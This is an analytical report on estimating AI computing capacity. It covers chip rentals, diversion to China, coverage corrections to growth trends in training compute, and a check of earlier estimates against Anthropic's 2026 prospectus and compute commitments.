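SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic for a fixed monthly fee, which shows how much this can matter. The site had about 276,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, when SpaceX's own AI laboratory was using all of it. The rental began in May 2026, but applying it to the 2025 estimates while holding everything else constant isolates its effect.

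| User | Before the rental | After the rental |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI laboratory | 635,000 H100e | 359,000 H100e |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 H100e | 1,466,000 H100e |
| Both | 1,825,000 H100e | 1,825,000 H100e |

With the contract, Anthropic goes from having 1.9 times as much computing as SpaceX's laboratory to 4.1 times as much. But SpaceX bought no new chips, and a satellite image of Memphis would have looked the same the day before the contract began and the day after.

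Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 leaves about 1.1 million for SpaceX's laboratory, but Anthropic also rents an undisclosed part of Colossus 2, so the laboratory may have had less. From October, Google's contract for 110,000 chips removes about another 280,000 H100e. Google could use these chips itself or rent them to its cloud customers, which would add another step between owner and user.

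### Chips diverted past export controls

A chip's location can be uncertain, as well as its user. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but some have reached the country anyway. Nvidia recorded these chips as sold to buyers elsewhere, so they are already part of the 20 million H100e, and adding them would count them twice. Correcting their location raises China's share and lowers that of other countries.

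Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had reached China in this way by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from allegations in court cases and press investigations that about 282,000 H100e went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the share of diversion that it thinks has become public (median 25 per cent, range 10 to 80 per cent), which gives 530,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total, so new evidence about either could change the result considerably.

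The other calculation starts from the market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that don't pass through such sellers. This gives 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two calculations, giving more weight to the one based on cases. Averaging narrows the range because errors in one can offset errors in the other. But both rely partly on the same press reports, so their errors may not be independent. The published range could therefore be too narrow.

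Other estimates are lower. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, extrapolated from known cases to a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adopted that median in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and added its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
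|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 H100e | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100e | 312,000 H100e | 452,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100e | 480,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's total is slightly higher than the sum of its figures for the two years because medians don't add exactly. Its 2025 figure is 1.5 times ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI assumes 30 per cent more chips, and about 19 per cent more computing per chip because it thinks a larger share of them were Blackwells.

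The three medians are within each other's ranges, but this is weak support for any of them because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took much of its market calculation from CNAS. The estimates are also sensitive to single events. For example, news of one large case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Trade statistics are a more independent source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the entire $3.2 billion difference was spent on AI chips, it would have bought about 125,000 H100e at Hopper prices or 220,000 at Blackwell prices. Countries' trade figures can differ for other reasons, and these cover only one route, but the difference supports a total in the hundreds of thousands.

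### Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider, and notes that such rentals are legal under current US law. Epoch AI's figure for diverted chips excludes these rentals, so an estimate of all the computing available to Chinese developers can add the two without double counting.

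ChinaTalk puts this rented computing at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It used tender documents and press reports to assign a range to each known project in Southeast Asia and to rentals in other regions, then multiplied the sum to allow for undiscovered projects. The Tencent deal amounts to about 37,500 H100e, less than 4 per cent of the total. Much of the estimate therefore depends on the multiplier and on a few larger projects, especially an Oracle site in Malaysia that ByteDance uses.

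Counting every chip that a Chinese company could have rented gives a looser limit. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold were available to rent commercially. That limit is almost nine times ChinaTalk's median, so it rules out very little.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can train large models on these chips, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. This is unconvincing because chips exchange most of their data during training with others in the same data centre, so the engineers' distance matters little.

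ChinaTalk arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, by adding rented chips to legal imports, diverted chips and chips made in China. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI industry would need and also reached about 2.8 million. The two writers didn't share their results until both had finished, but the second writer cautions that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

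Accounting for these users makes the world ceiling more informative. From the chips in operation at the end of 2025, the table subtracts those used by these users, by the leading American developers, and for all other purposes at Google and Meta.

| Millions of H100e | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|
| World stock in operation | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Google and Meta, all uses of their own chips | 5.1 | 4.2 |
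| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI laboratory | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Chinese users, at home and abroad | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Left for everyone else | 4.5 | 1.4 |

"Everyone else" includes Microsoft, Amazon and most of the world's other cloud customers. 1.4 million H100e seems too few for all of them, so either the average lag was shorter than two quarters or some of the estimates are too high. The subtraction double-counts the TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google, and the Chinese figure includes some chips that weren't yet running. Correcting both errors would leave more chips for everyone else, so a two-quarter lag remains possible but looks less likely than a lag of about one quarter.

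## Correcting growth rates for missing data

Chip sales can show roughly how much computing a set of estimates leaves out at one date. A forecast depends more on whether the missing share is growing or shrinking.

### The coverage formula

The coverage ratio, c, is the share of the true total that a data source records. If the true totals at two dates are X₁ and X₂, the source records c₁X₁ and c₂X₂. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives

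observed growth = true growth × (c₂ / c₁).

A source that records half of the total at both dates understates each level by a factor of two but still gives the correct growth rate. If the share it records changes between the dates, the growth rate is wrong too. For example, when a company moves from buying chips to leasing them, its capital expenditure captures a smaller share of the total.

Suppose a developer's computing triples each year while coverage falls from 90 to 60 per cent over two years.

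| Year | True total | Coverage | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 2 | 900 | 60% | 540 |

The recorded total grows sixfold in two years, or about 2.45-fold a year, while the true total grows ninefold, or threefold a year. The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor, so the recorded series gives 9.3 months when the true figure is 7.6. An analyst who extrapolated the recorded series for three more years would forecast about 7,900, a third of the true 24,300. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.67 because of the computing already missing in year 2, and by a further factor of 1.84 because the recorded growth rate is too low.

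Over n years, the measured yearly growth factor equals the true one multiplied by the nth root of c₂/c₁, where c₁ and c₂ are coverage at the start and end of the period. The same fall in coverage therefore distorts long-run trends much less than estimates of growth over the past year or two. If coverage fell from 90 to 60 per cent over ten years, for example, true threefold yearly growth would be measured as 2.88-fold.

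When a source misses a constant number of dollars or chips, the missing share shrinks as the total grows, so the source overstates growth. If it always misses 50 units while the true total rises from 100 to 300, it records a rise from 50 to 250, which is fivefold growth instead of threefold.

Reporting delays follow the same formula. If the true total triples each year, a source that is always three months late records 76 per cent of the current total but still gives the correct growth rate. If its delay lengthens from three months to nine over a year, its figures cover only six months of real growth and show a 1.7-fold increase instead of a threefold one.

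### OpenAI's growth with hosted computing

Epoch AI's median estimates of OpenAI's computing probably leave out the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models. The table adds Epoch AI's high estimate for these machines at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives no separate share for 2024, so the 10 per cent for that year is only an illustrative assumption.

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
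| OpenAI's own fleet | 384,000 H100e | 1,740,000 H100e | 4.53-fold |
| Hosted computing, relative to the fleet | 10% (assumed) | 25% (high estimate) | – |
| Wider total | 422,000 H100e | 2,175,000 H100e | 5.15-fold |
| Coverage of the wider total | 91% | 80% | – |

If the two shares were swapped, the wider total would have grown 4.0-fold. If they were equal, it would have grown 4.5-fold, whatever their size. No public figure shows which case is right, but this matters less than whether the estimate is based on power or spending. For OpenAI's own fleet, estimating from power gives 4.5-fold growth, while estimating from spending gives 3.2-fold.

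### Available corrections

Several methods can fill a gap in a series. Each depends on an assumption that outsiders can often check only in part.

| Correction | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the coverage ratio | An independent total exists | Coverage is itself uncertain, or the total comes from the same data |
| Join two series where they overlap | The two keep a constant ratio | The ratio drifts |
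| Estimate missing models from benchmark scores | A given score takes the same compute in old and new models | Newer models reach the score with less |
| Estimate missing models from the developer's chips | The largest run takes a stable share of them | The developer changes its priorities |
| Treat missing values as bounds | The bounds are correct | The range is too wide to be useful |
| Capture-recapture | Two databases find models independently | One copies the other |
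| Simulate correlated errors | The analyst knows which errors move together | A wrong correlation gives a false range |

**Dividing by coverage.** Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 15 per cent of the computing power delivered worldwide when it launched in November 2025, and an estimated 46 per cent of operating computing a year later. The two shares use slightly different totals. If they are comparable, better coverage alone multiplied the capacity in the database by about 3.1, on top of any real construction. The later share could be from 30 to 79 per cent, which would put that factor between 2.0 and 5.3. An analyst can correct for this by dividing the capacity in the database at each date by the share covered. Following the original 13 sites through the year instead would measure only their growth, not the world's.

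Coverage can also rise for years and then fall. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 70 notable base models for 2023, 44 of them with known training compute. Since 2010 the full count has grown by 12 per cent a year and the count with known compute by 18 per cent. If both rates continued, there would be 155 models in 2030, 140 of them with known compute, and by 2032 the count with known compute would exceed the full count, which is impossible. The 18 per cent rate must therefore include some improvement in coverage, which can't continue for long.

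The number of models with known compute has fallen since 2021. Epoch AI attributes this mostly to incomplete data, because small models take time to gather the citations that make them notable and leading developers publish fewer details. In one scenario, it assumes the whole decline is a reporting delay and applies the faster growth rate from before 2021. This gives about twice as many notable models in 2030 as its median scenario.

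**Joining two series.** An estimator can continue OpenAI's power-based series with the spending-based one by multiplying the spending series by the ratio of the power estimate to the spending estimate at a date when both exist. This is safe only if the ratio stays about the same throughout the overlap, but it rose from 0.76 at the end of 2024 to 1.06 at the end of 2025. Joining the series at the earlier date would put OpenAI at 1.24 million H100e at the end of 2025, 28 per cent below the power estimate.

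Staff numbers have the same problem. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, used figures from market-research firms and found that staff grew 2.0-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold at Anthropic. Press reports collected by Epoch AI give 1.7-fold for OpenAI and threefold for Anthropic. For OpenAI, the two sources agreed until the end of 2023, after which the press figures were about half as high. An analyst who switched from the market-research figures to the press figures at that point would have recorded a large drop in staff that never happened. For Anthropic, the press figures started lower and have been catching up, so they show faster growth.

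Heninger and Kidd also avoid annualised revenue, because companies report it only for some months. If a company tends to publish after a strong month, its series covers good months better than bad ones. Some sources give only a year or a month for their staff counts, so analysts have to assume an exact date, and changing it can move the yearly growth factor by 0.4.

**Estimating from benchmark scores.** Imputation means filling in missing values with estimates. Epoch AI, for example, imputed its lower figure for GPT-4.5 from a curve of benchmark scores against compute. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3.1-405B.

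Random errors like these partly cancel out across many models, but algorithmic progress causes an error that is consistently in one direction. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Estimates of this progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If the true compute of new models tripled in a year, a curve that wasn't updated would show growth of 5.4-fold to 16-fold.

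Epoch AI reduces this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not impute a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and its training compute would have looked too large. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using more compute when they answer. Its database labels imputed values so that users can remove them. Epoch AI advises doing so when studying how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the imputed values are themselves calculated from benchmark scores.

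**Estimating from the developer's chips.** If OpenAI's largest training run always used the same share of its fleet, the run would grow as fast as the fleet. A smooth curve through the year-end estimates gives a fleet of about 199,000 H100e in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably in training, and 817,000 a year later. GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶ operations by the hardware estimate, so a constant share would imply roughly 8 × 10²⁶ for a model trained in mid-2025. But Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released that August, took less than GPT-4.5. If so, this method's estimate for GPT-5 would be at least four times too high. OpenAI may have trained a larger model that it didn't release, but a trend in released models wouldn't include it.

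For some models, it is easier to tell whether training compute was above or below a threshold than to estimate the amount. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train. It gave no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but inferred from their quality and their developers' resources that they were above the threshold. It named another 22 that were probably but not certainly below it. If the 33 are right, the true number was between 33 and 55.

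The range can be wider for smaller models, which attract less attention. An older Epoch AI dataset had 81 models above 10²³ operations and another 86 that might have been above that level, so the upper bound was more than double the lower bound.

**Capture-recapture.** Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Applied to databases, the estimate is

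total = entries in A × entries in B / entries in both.

Suppose there are 100 large models, database A lists 60 of them, database B lists 50, and 30 are in both. The formula gives the correct total of 100, although the two databases together contain only 80 models. Now suppose B's editors copy 20 entries that B lacked from A. B then has 70 entries, 50 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 84. An analyst would conclude that only four models are missing when the true number is still 20.

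Copying is a serious risk here because many analysts start from Epoch AI's data. Databases compiled separately can have the same problem, since famous models tend to be in all of them and unannounced models are in none. The method also estimates only how many models are missing, not how large they were, so it is a poor way to correct a trend that depends on the few largest runs.

**Simulating correlated errors.** An error that changes two totals by the same proportion cancels out of the growth rate, just as a constant coverage ratio does. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic's reported spending for 2024 and 2025 could be off by about 20 per cent in each year, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors. If the errors are lognormal with the same spread, the logarithm of the uncertainty factor for growth is √(2(1 − ρ)) times the logarithm of the factor for one total, where ρ is the correlation.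 The table applies this formula to Anthropic's 2.72-fold growth in spending.

| Correlation | Uncertainty factor | 90% range for growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 2.1–3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 2.3–3.3 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 |

The same calculation for OpenAI's fleet gives growth of 3.0-fold to 6.7-fold in 2025 if the errors at the two dates are independent, and 3.4-fold to 6.0-fold if their correlation is 0.5. Some of the errors are clearly shared, because if OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover whole buildings in one year, they probably do in the other. Rounding errors are separate for each year, so a correlation of 1 would be too high.

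### The fivefold trend in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated in November) states that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The trend uses models that were among the five largest.

Analysts' choices can move the result by almost as much as that interval, even when they use similar data.

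| Data up to | Models and period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | All notable models, from 2010 | 4.1-fold |
| May 2024 | Ten largest at release, from 2018 | 4.2-fold |
| May 2024 | The same, including two AlphaGo systems | 3.3-fold |
| May 2024 | Ten largest language models, from mid-2020 | 5.0-fold |
| January 2025 | Large non-Chinese language models, from 2018 | 4.8-fold |

The first four rows come from an analysis in which Epoch AI recommended summarising recent growth as four- to fivefold. The AlphaGo systems, which learned to play the board game Go, used unusually large amounts of compute in 2017, so including them makes later growth look slower. The language-model figure in the fourth row has an interval of 3.1-fold to 7.3-fold. Epoch AI's figure for all models since 2010 is 4.4-fold.

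The last row comes from a comparison of Chinese and other models, for which Epoch AI imputed the undisclosed compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them did not noticeably change the results. This is reassuring for the period up to January 2025, but it is weak evidence about models released since then. Many of those are reasoning models, for which Epoch AI doesn't use imputation.

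The most precise estimates also come from the more open developers. Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 estimates on its mid-2025 list as high-precision, and none of the nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations to train, based only on comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It labelled its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

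The size of the published increase also reflects the shortage of data on closed models after early 2025. Epoch AI states that the trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At fivefold growth a year, a line starting in January 2020 would reach that level after 5.7 years, in autumn 2025, and would reach nearly 60,000-fold by November 2026. The 10,000 figure is rounded, but it is consistent with a trend whose newest well-measured models are from 2025.

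Some analysts leave such gaps unfilled. Heninger and Kidd, for example, gave no trend in staff numbers for Meta's AI division, xAI or DeepSeek because they had too few observations. Leaving out a trend avoids false precision, but a forecast for the whole industry still requires an assumption about the missing companies.

Bounds are a better test of the fivefold figure than imputation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, the largest model at its release in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest known run in September 2026 was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Since undisclosed runs can only raise the record, the largest run grew at least 3.2-fold a year over those 6.3 years, if both estimates are right. For faster growth rates, the table shows how large the largest run would have to be, and how many chips it would need if it lasted 120 days at 30 per cent of peak 8-bit speed.

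| Yearly growth since GPT-3 | Largest run by September 2026 | Multiple of Grok 4 | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 80,000 H100e |
| 4-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 | 300,000 H100e |
| 5-fold | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 15 | 1.2 million H100e |
| 6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 48 | 3.9 million H100e |

Several developers had enough chips for the training run that fourfold growth requires, even at half the assumed utilisation. The run for fivefold growth would have occupied most of the largest known data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100e, for four months. At half the utilisation, it would have needed more chips than that site has, although developers can split a run across several sites. The run for sixfold growth would have needed more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The remaining range is therefore about 3.2-fold to fivefold a year since 2020, and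 fourfold is a reasonable central figure.

This range depends on a single model at each end, but the long period limits the effect of an error in either model's compute. An error of a factor of 2 would change the yearly growth factor by about 12 per cent.

Growth since mid-2025 is far less certain. Grok 4, released that July, is still the largest training run on the public record, so a forecaster who relied on that record alone would conclude that growth had stopped. The record is also consistent with the largest run having kept growing fivefold a year, in which case it would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, which 560,000 H100e could perform in 120 days.

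### Preventing the analyst from choosing the result

An analyst can reach almost any conclusion by choosing among these corrections. For OpenAI's growth in 2025, the calculations above give central figures from 3.2-fold to 5.15-fold, each supported by a reasonable argument. An analyst could add a rising share of hosted computing to show that AI is speeding up, or use the spending estimates to show a slowdown.

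Writing down the rule before calculating the result is a useful safeguard. For OpenAI, the rule could be to use the same method at both dates and assume the same hosted share for both, unless a published source gives different shares. For the training trend, the rule could be to report only bounds after a set date, because too few of the largest models after that date have reliable estimates.

In its comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI chose the shape of its trend lines using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. When two scores were close, it used further tests to decide. It reported that without those tests, its growth estimate for non-Chinese models would have been 4.3-fold instead of 4.8-fold.

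A rule for correcting missing data can still be a bad one. No formula could settle whether to leave out the AlphaGo systems, and leaving them out raised the growth rate from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold. Epoch AI published both figures, so readers who disagree with the exclusion can use the lower one. Analysts who correct for missing data should likewise publish the uncorrected series next to the corrected one. If new evidence justifies changing the rule, they should also give the result under the old rule.

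The analyst should also report how large a gap would overturn the conclusion. Rearranging the coverage formula gives

c₂ / c₁ needed = observed growth / growth that would overturn the conclusion.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computing roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI's grew 4.53-fold, based on power. Missing data would overturn the claim that OpenAI's computing grew faster than the world's only if the coverage ratio at the end of 2025 was 1.51 times the ratio a year earlier. Even if the 2025 estimate missed nothing, the 2024 estimate would have to have missed computing equal to half of OpenAI's own fleet. Hosted computing is unlikely to explain that, since Epoch AI's upper bound for it in 2025 was half the fleet.

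The spending estimates give 3.24-fold growth, so if they are right, a rise in coverage of only 8 per cent would be enough to overturn the claim. The claim holds up under plausible changes in hosted computing if the power estimates are right, but it depends heavily on choosing them over the spending estimates.

An equivalent test for the training trend is to calculate how large an undisclosed run a growth rate would require. If fourfold growth continued to September 2026, some developer must have completed a run about 3.7 times as large as Grok 4's by then.

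## Testing the estimates against audited accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 and 10 November, adding third-quarter results and a total for its commitments. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). A US prospectus includes audited annual accounts, so analysts could check their estimates for 2025 against them. The 2026 figures are weaker evidence because interim results are usually unaudited. Anthropic's total for compute and infrastructure draws on several lines of its accounts, so the auditor may have checked those lines but not the total.

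### Anthropic's spending in 2025

The table compares earlier estimates with the figures in press accounts of the prospectus and its drafts.

| Quantity | Earlier estimate | Prospectus | Error in the estimate | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low | Definition, perhaps timing |
| Total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | More than $12.6 billion | At least 23% too low | Costs left out of the reported loss |
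| Revenue, January to September 2025 | $2.55 billion | $2.55 billion | Under 1% | – |
| Payments to Amazon, January to September 2025 | $2.66 billion | $4.4 billion to all suppliers | Cannot be measured | Narrower scope |
| Sales through cloud partners, 2025 | About $1 billion | $2.16 billion | Up to 54% too low | Assumed fee rate |

Actual compute spending was 8 per cent higher than the reported $6.8 billion that Epoch AI used, well within the error of about 20 per cent that Epoch AI allowed for. The $0.5 billion difference probably comes mostly from differing definitions. The press reports covered cloud computing, while Anthropic's figure covers compute and infrastructure, which can include networking or equipment that no cloud company billed. Timing may also have contributed if the reported total included a projection for the last months of the year. The difference matters little for an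 estimate of chips, because the price Anthropic paid per chip-hour is uncertain by a factor of about 1.28 either way.

In October 2025 the journalist Ed Zitron reported, from a separate leak, that Anthropic had paid Amazon $2.66 billion through September, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. OSnews' *This is how much Anthropic and Cursor spend on Amazon Web Services* quotes both figures. If the Amazon figure is right, Amazon received about 60 per cent of the $4.4 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those months. That share is plausible, since Epoch AI assumed that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of Anthropic's power, and Amazon rents out other chips too.

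The revenue estimate was almost exactly right. Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* reports that revenue rose 1,206 per cent to $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which implies $2.55 billion in the same period of 2025.

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total expenses was too low. Epoch added the company's reported loss before depreciation to its revenue and got $9.7 billion. Reports on the prospectus give revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss above $8 billion, so expenses were more than $12.6 billion. A loss before depreciation excludes the falling value of equipment, and companies often exclude pay in shares as well. Anthropic owned little equipment in 2025, so pay in shares probably accounts for more of the $2.9 billion gap than depreciation does.

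Anthropic's 2026 results show how large such exclusions can be. Business Today gives an adjusted operating profit of $4.1 billion for the first nine months, but without the adjustments Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion. The adjustments removed $5.4 billion, or 16 per cent of operating costs. Exclusions on that scale would explain much, but perhaps not all, of the 2025 gap. The loss that Epoch AI used may also have been a projection.

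Anthropic's accumulated losses give a rough upper limit on its 2025 expenses. The newsletter thezvi puts those losses at $132.9 billion at the end of June 2026. Subtracting the $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026 and $40.8 billion of earlier changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments leaves $11.4 billion for all other losses up to the end of 2025. Even if all of it arose in 2025, that year's expenses were no more than about $16 billion.

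Changes in the value of the notes are large enough to ruin an estimate based on net loss. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes its investors hold become worth more, and Anthropic records the increase as a loss. An analyst who added its net loss to its revenue for the first half of 2026 would get expenses of $97 billion, nearly six times its actual operating costs of $17 billion.

### From a good total to a poor forecast

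An accurate total for 2025 was not enough to forecast 2026. The table extends two smooth growth curves into 2026 and compares them with what Anthropic spent. One curve uses the annual totals reported in the press, $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025. The other uses the prospectus figures for the first half and full year of 2025.

| Period in 2026 | Forecast from annual totals | Forecast from half-year figures | Actual |
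|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $3.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $3.9 billion | $6.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Third quarter | $5.0 billion | $9.3 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Nine months | $12.0 billion | $20.1 billion | $18.8 billion |

The forecast from annual totals is 36 per cent too low. Replacing $6.8 billion with the correct $7.33 billion raises it only to $13.8 billion, so most of the error comes from the growth rate. Spending accelerated during 2025, which is visible in the half-year figures but not in two annual totals. The forecast based on the half-year figures is only 7 per cent too high, but they became public in October 2026, so an outsider couldn't have made that forecast in January.

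The third-quarter jump in spending probably overstates the growth in chips. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed its operating loss for the quarter mainly to extra short-term computing and to costs that didn't immediately use cash. Short-term computing typically costs more per unit, according to the prospectus.

### Serving and research in the first half of 2026

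Tom's Hardware estimated by subtraction how much computing went to research and internal use, which Anthropic doesn't report.

| Compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Outside estimate |
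| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Outside estimate |

The amounts for free access are upper limits. For early 2025, the limit is almost exactly Anthropic's entire spending on sales, marketing and partnerships, the category that includes free use. If free access had cost nothing in the first half of 2026, training, research and internal use would have cost $6.57 billion. Their share of the total was therefore between 66 and 73 per cent, assuming that cost of revenue consisted entirely of computing. If it also included other costs, such as customer support, the share would be higher.

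This remainder is an imprecise measure of research compute because it includes staff using Claude for other work and depends on the undisclosed split of shared machines.

The split also changed quickly. The minimum for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold. Applying the early-2025 minimum share of 51 per cent to the 2026 total would have given an estimate of $4.6 billion for training, research and internal use, which is at least 22 per cent too low.

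### Following the commitments

Anthropic's published commitments rose from about $55 billion to $900.9 billion in less than a year, but the figures do not all measure the same thing.

| Disclosure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the end of 2025 | $54.6 billion | Non-cancellable purchases, without leases yet to commence |
| Agreements made after the end of 2025 | Over $417 billion | New contracts lasting one to 20 years |
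| Confidential draft, reported on 29 September | $518 billion | Contracts with six partners, some cancellable |
| Public filing, 26 October | Left blank | – |
| Amendment, 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchases, leases and short-term commitments with fixed amounts |
| Amendment, 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same |

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. Bloomberg, followed by Hindustan Times, instead describes it as the total of agreements made since the end of 2025. Bloomberg's reading fits the other figures better. If Anthropic had signed for $417 billion on 31 December, its year-end totals should have included it, but they showed only about $55 billion of purchases and $50 billion of leases that had not yet started.

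CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* lists amounts for six partners that add up to the $518 billion in the draft: $161.2 billion for Broadcom-related leases, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI business, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip designer AMD. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up 80 per cent of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic called non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

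The draft total apparently left out contracts that already existed. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, described a draft with the same rounded amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

Adding purchases and leases at each date gives a more consistent series.

| | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 | November amendment |
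|---|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | About $50 billion | $321 billion | $451 billion |
| Purchases and other commitments | $55 billion | $266 billion | $450 billion |
| Total | $105 billion | $587 billion | $901 billion |

The November figure for purchases and other commitments also includes short-term commitments and leases that have already started. Even so, most of the rise since the end of 2025 comes from new contracts. The total grew by $482 billion in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware counts about $245 billion of new minimum commitments, including leases, between then and the public filing. Together, these two amounts make up more than 90 per cent of the rise.

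Much of the apparent jump from $518 billion to $895 billion in five weeks probably comes from counting more kinds of contract. On the wider basis, Anthropic had already committed $587 billion by June. Between the draft and the November amendment, the amounts for SpaceX, Microsoft and Google rose by about $60 billion, a sixth of the jump. Another $86 billion was for Nscale and Lambda. After removing AMD's contract, which has no fixed amount, about $250 billion of the November total remains for contracts and leases with companies outside the draft's list of six. Some of these may be new.

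Outside analysts who tried to fill the blank in the October filing got very different totals. Forlini added $125–150 billion of expected payments for Google-designed chips to the $417 billion and got $542–567 billion. Tom's Hardware added up the named contracts and got $782–807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion combines commitments with possible spending on different terms.

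The estimate from Tom's Hardware came within about 13 per cent of Anthropic's own total in the 2 November amendment, partly because two errors offset each other. The estimate included $145 billion to $170 billion of contracts without fixed amounts, which Anthropic leaves out. Without those contracts, the estimate falls to $637 billion, 29 per cent below Anthropic's total.

### Fixed sums, cancellable sums and annual spending

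Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions or was subject to termination rights. For example, a supplier might still have to obtain financing or a building. Part of the other $681.6 billion may not be fixed either, although it appears to be.

Anthropic can end its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods finish in January and March 2027. The fees are $3.1 billion a month, so it could avoid about $9 billion for July to September 2027. But IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* reports that only $4.2 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is conditional or terminable. Anthropic therefore seems either to leave the avoidable SpaceX fees out of its total or to count them among the firmer commitments. If the total includes the SpaceX contracts in full, about $85 billion more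 is cancellable, and the fixed amount is closer to $600 billion.

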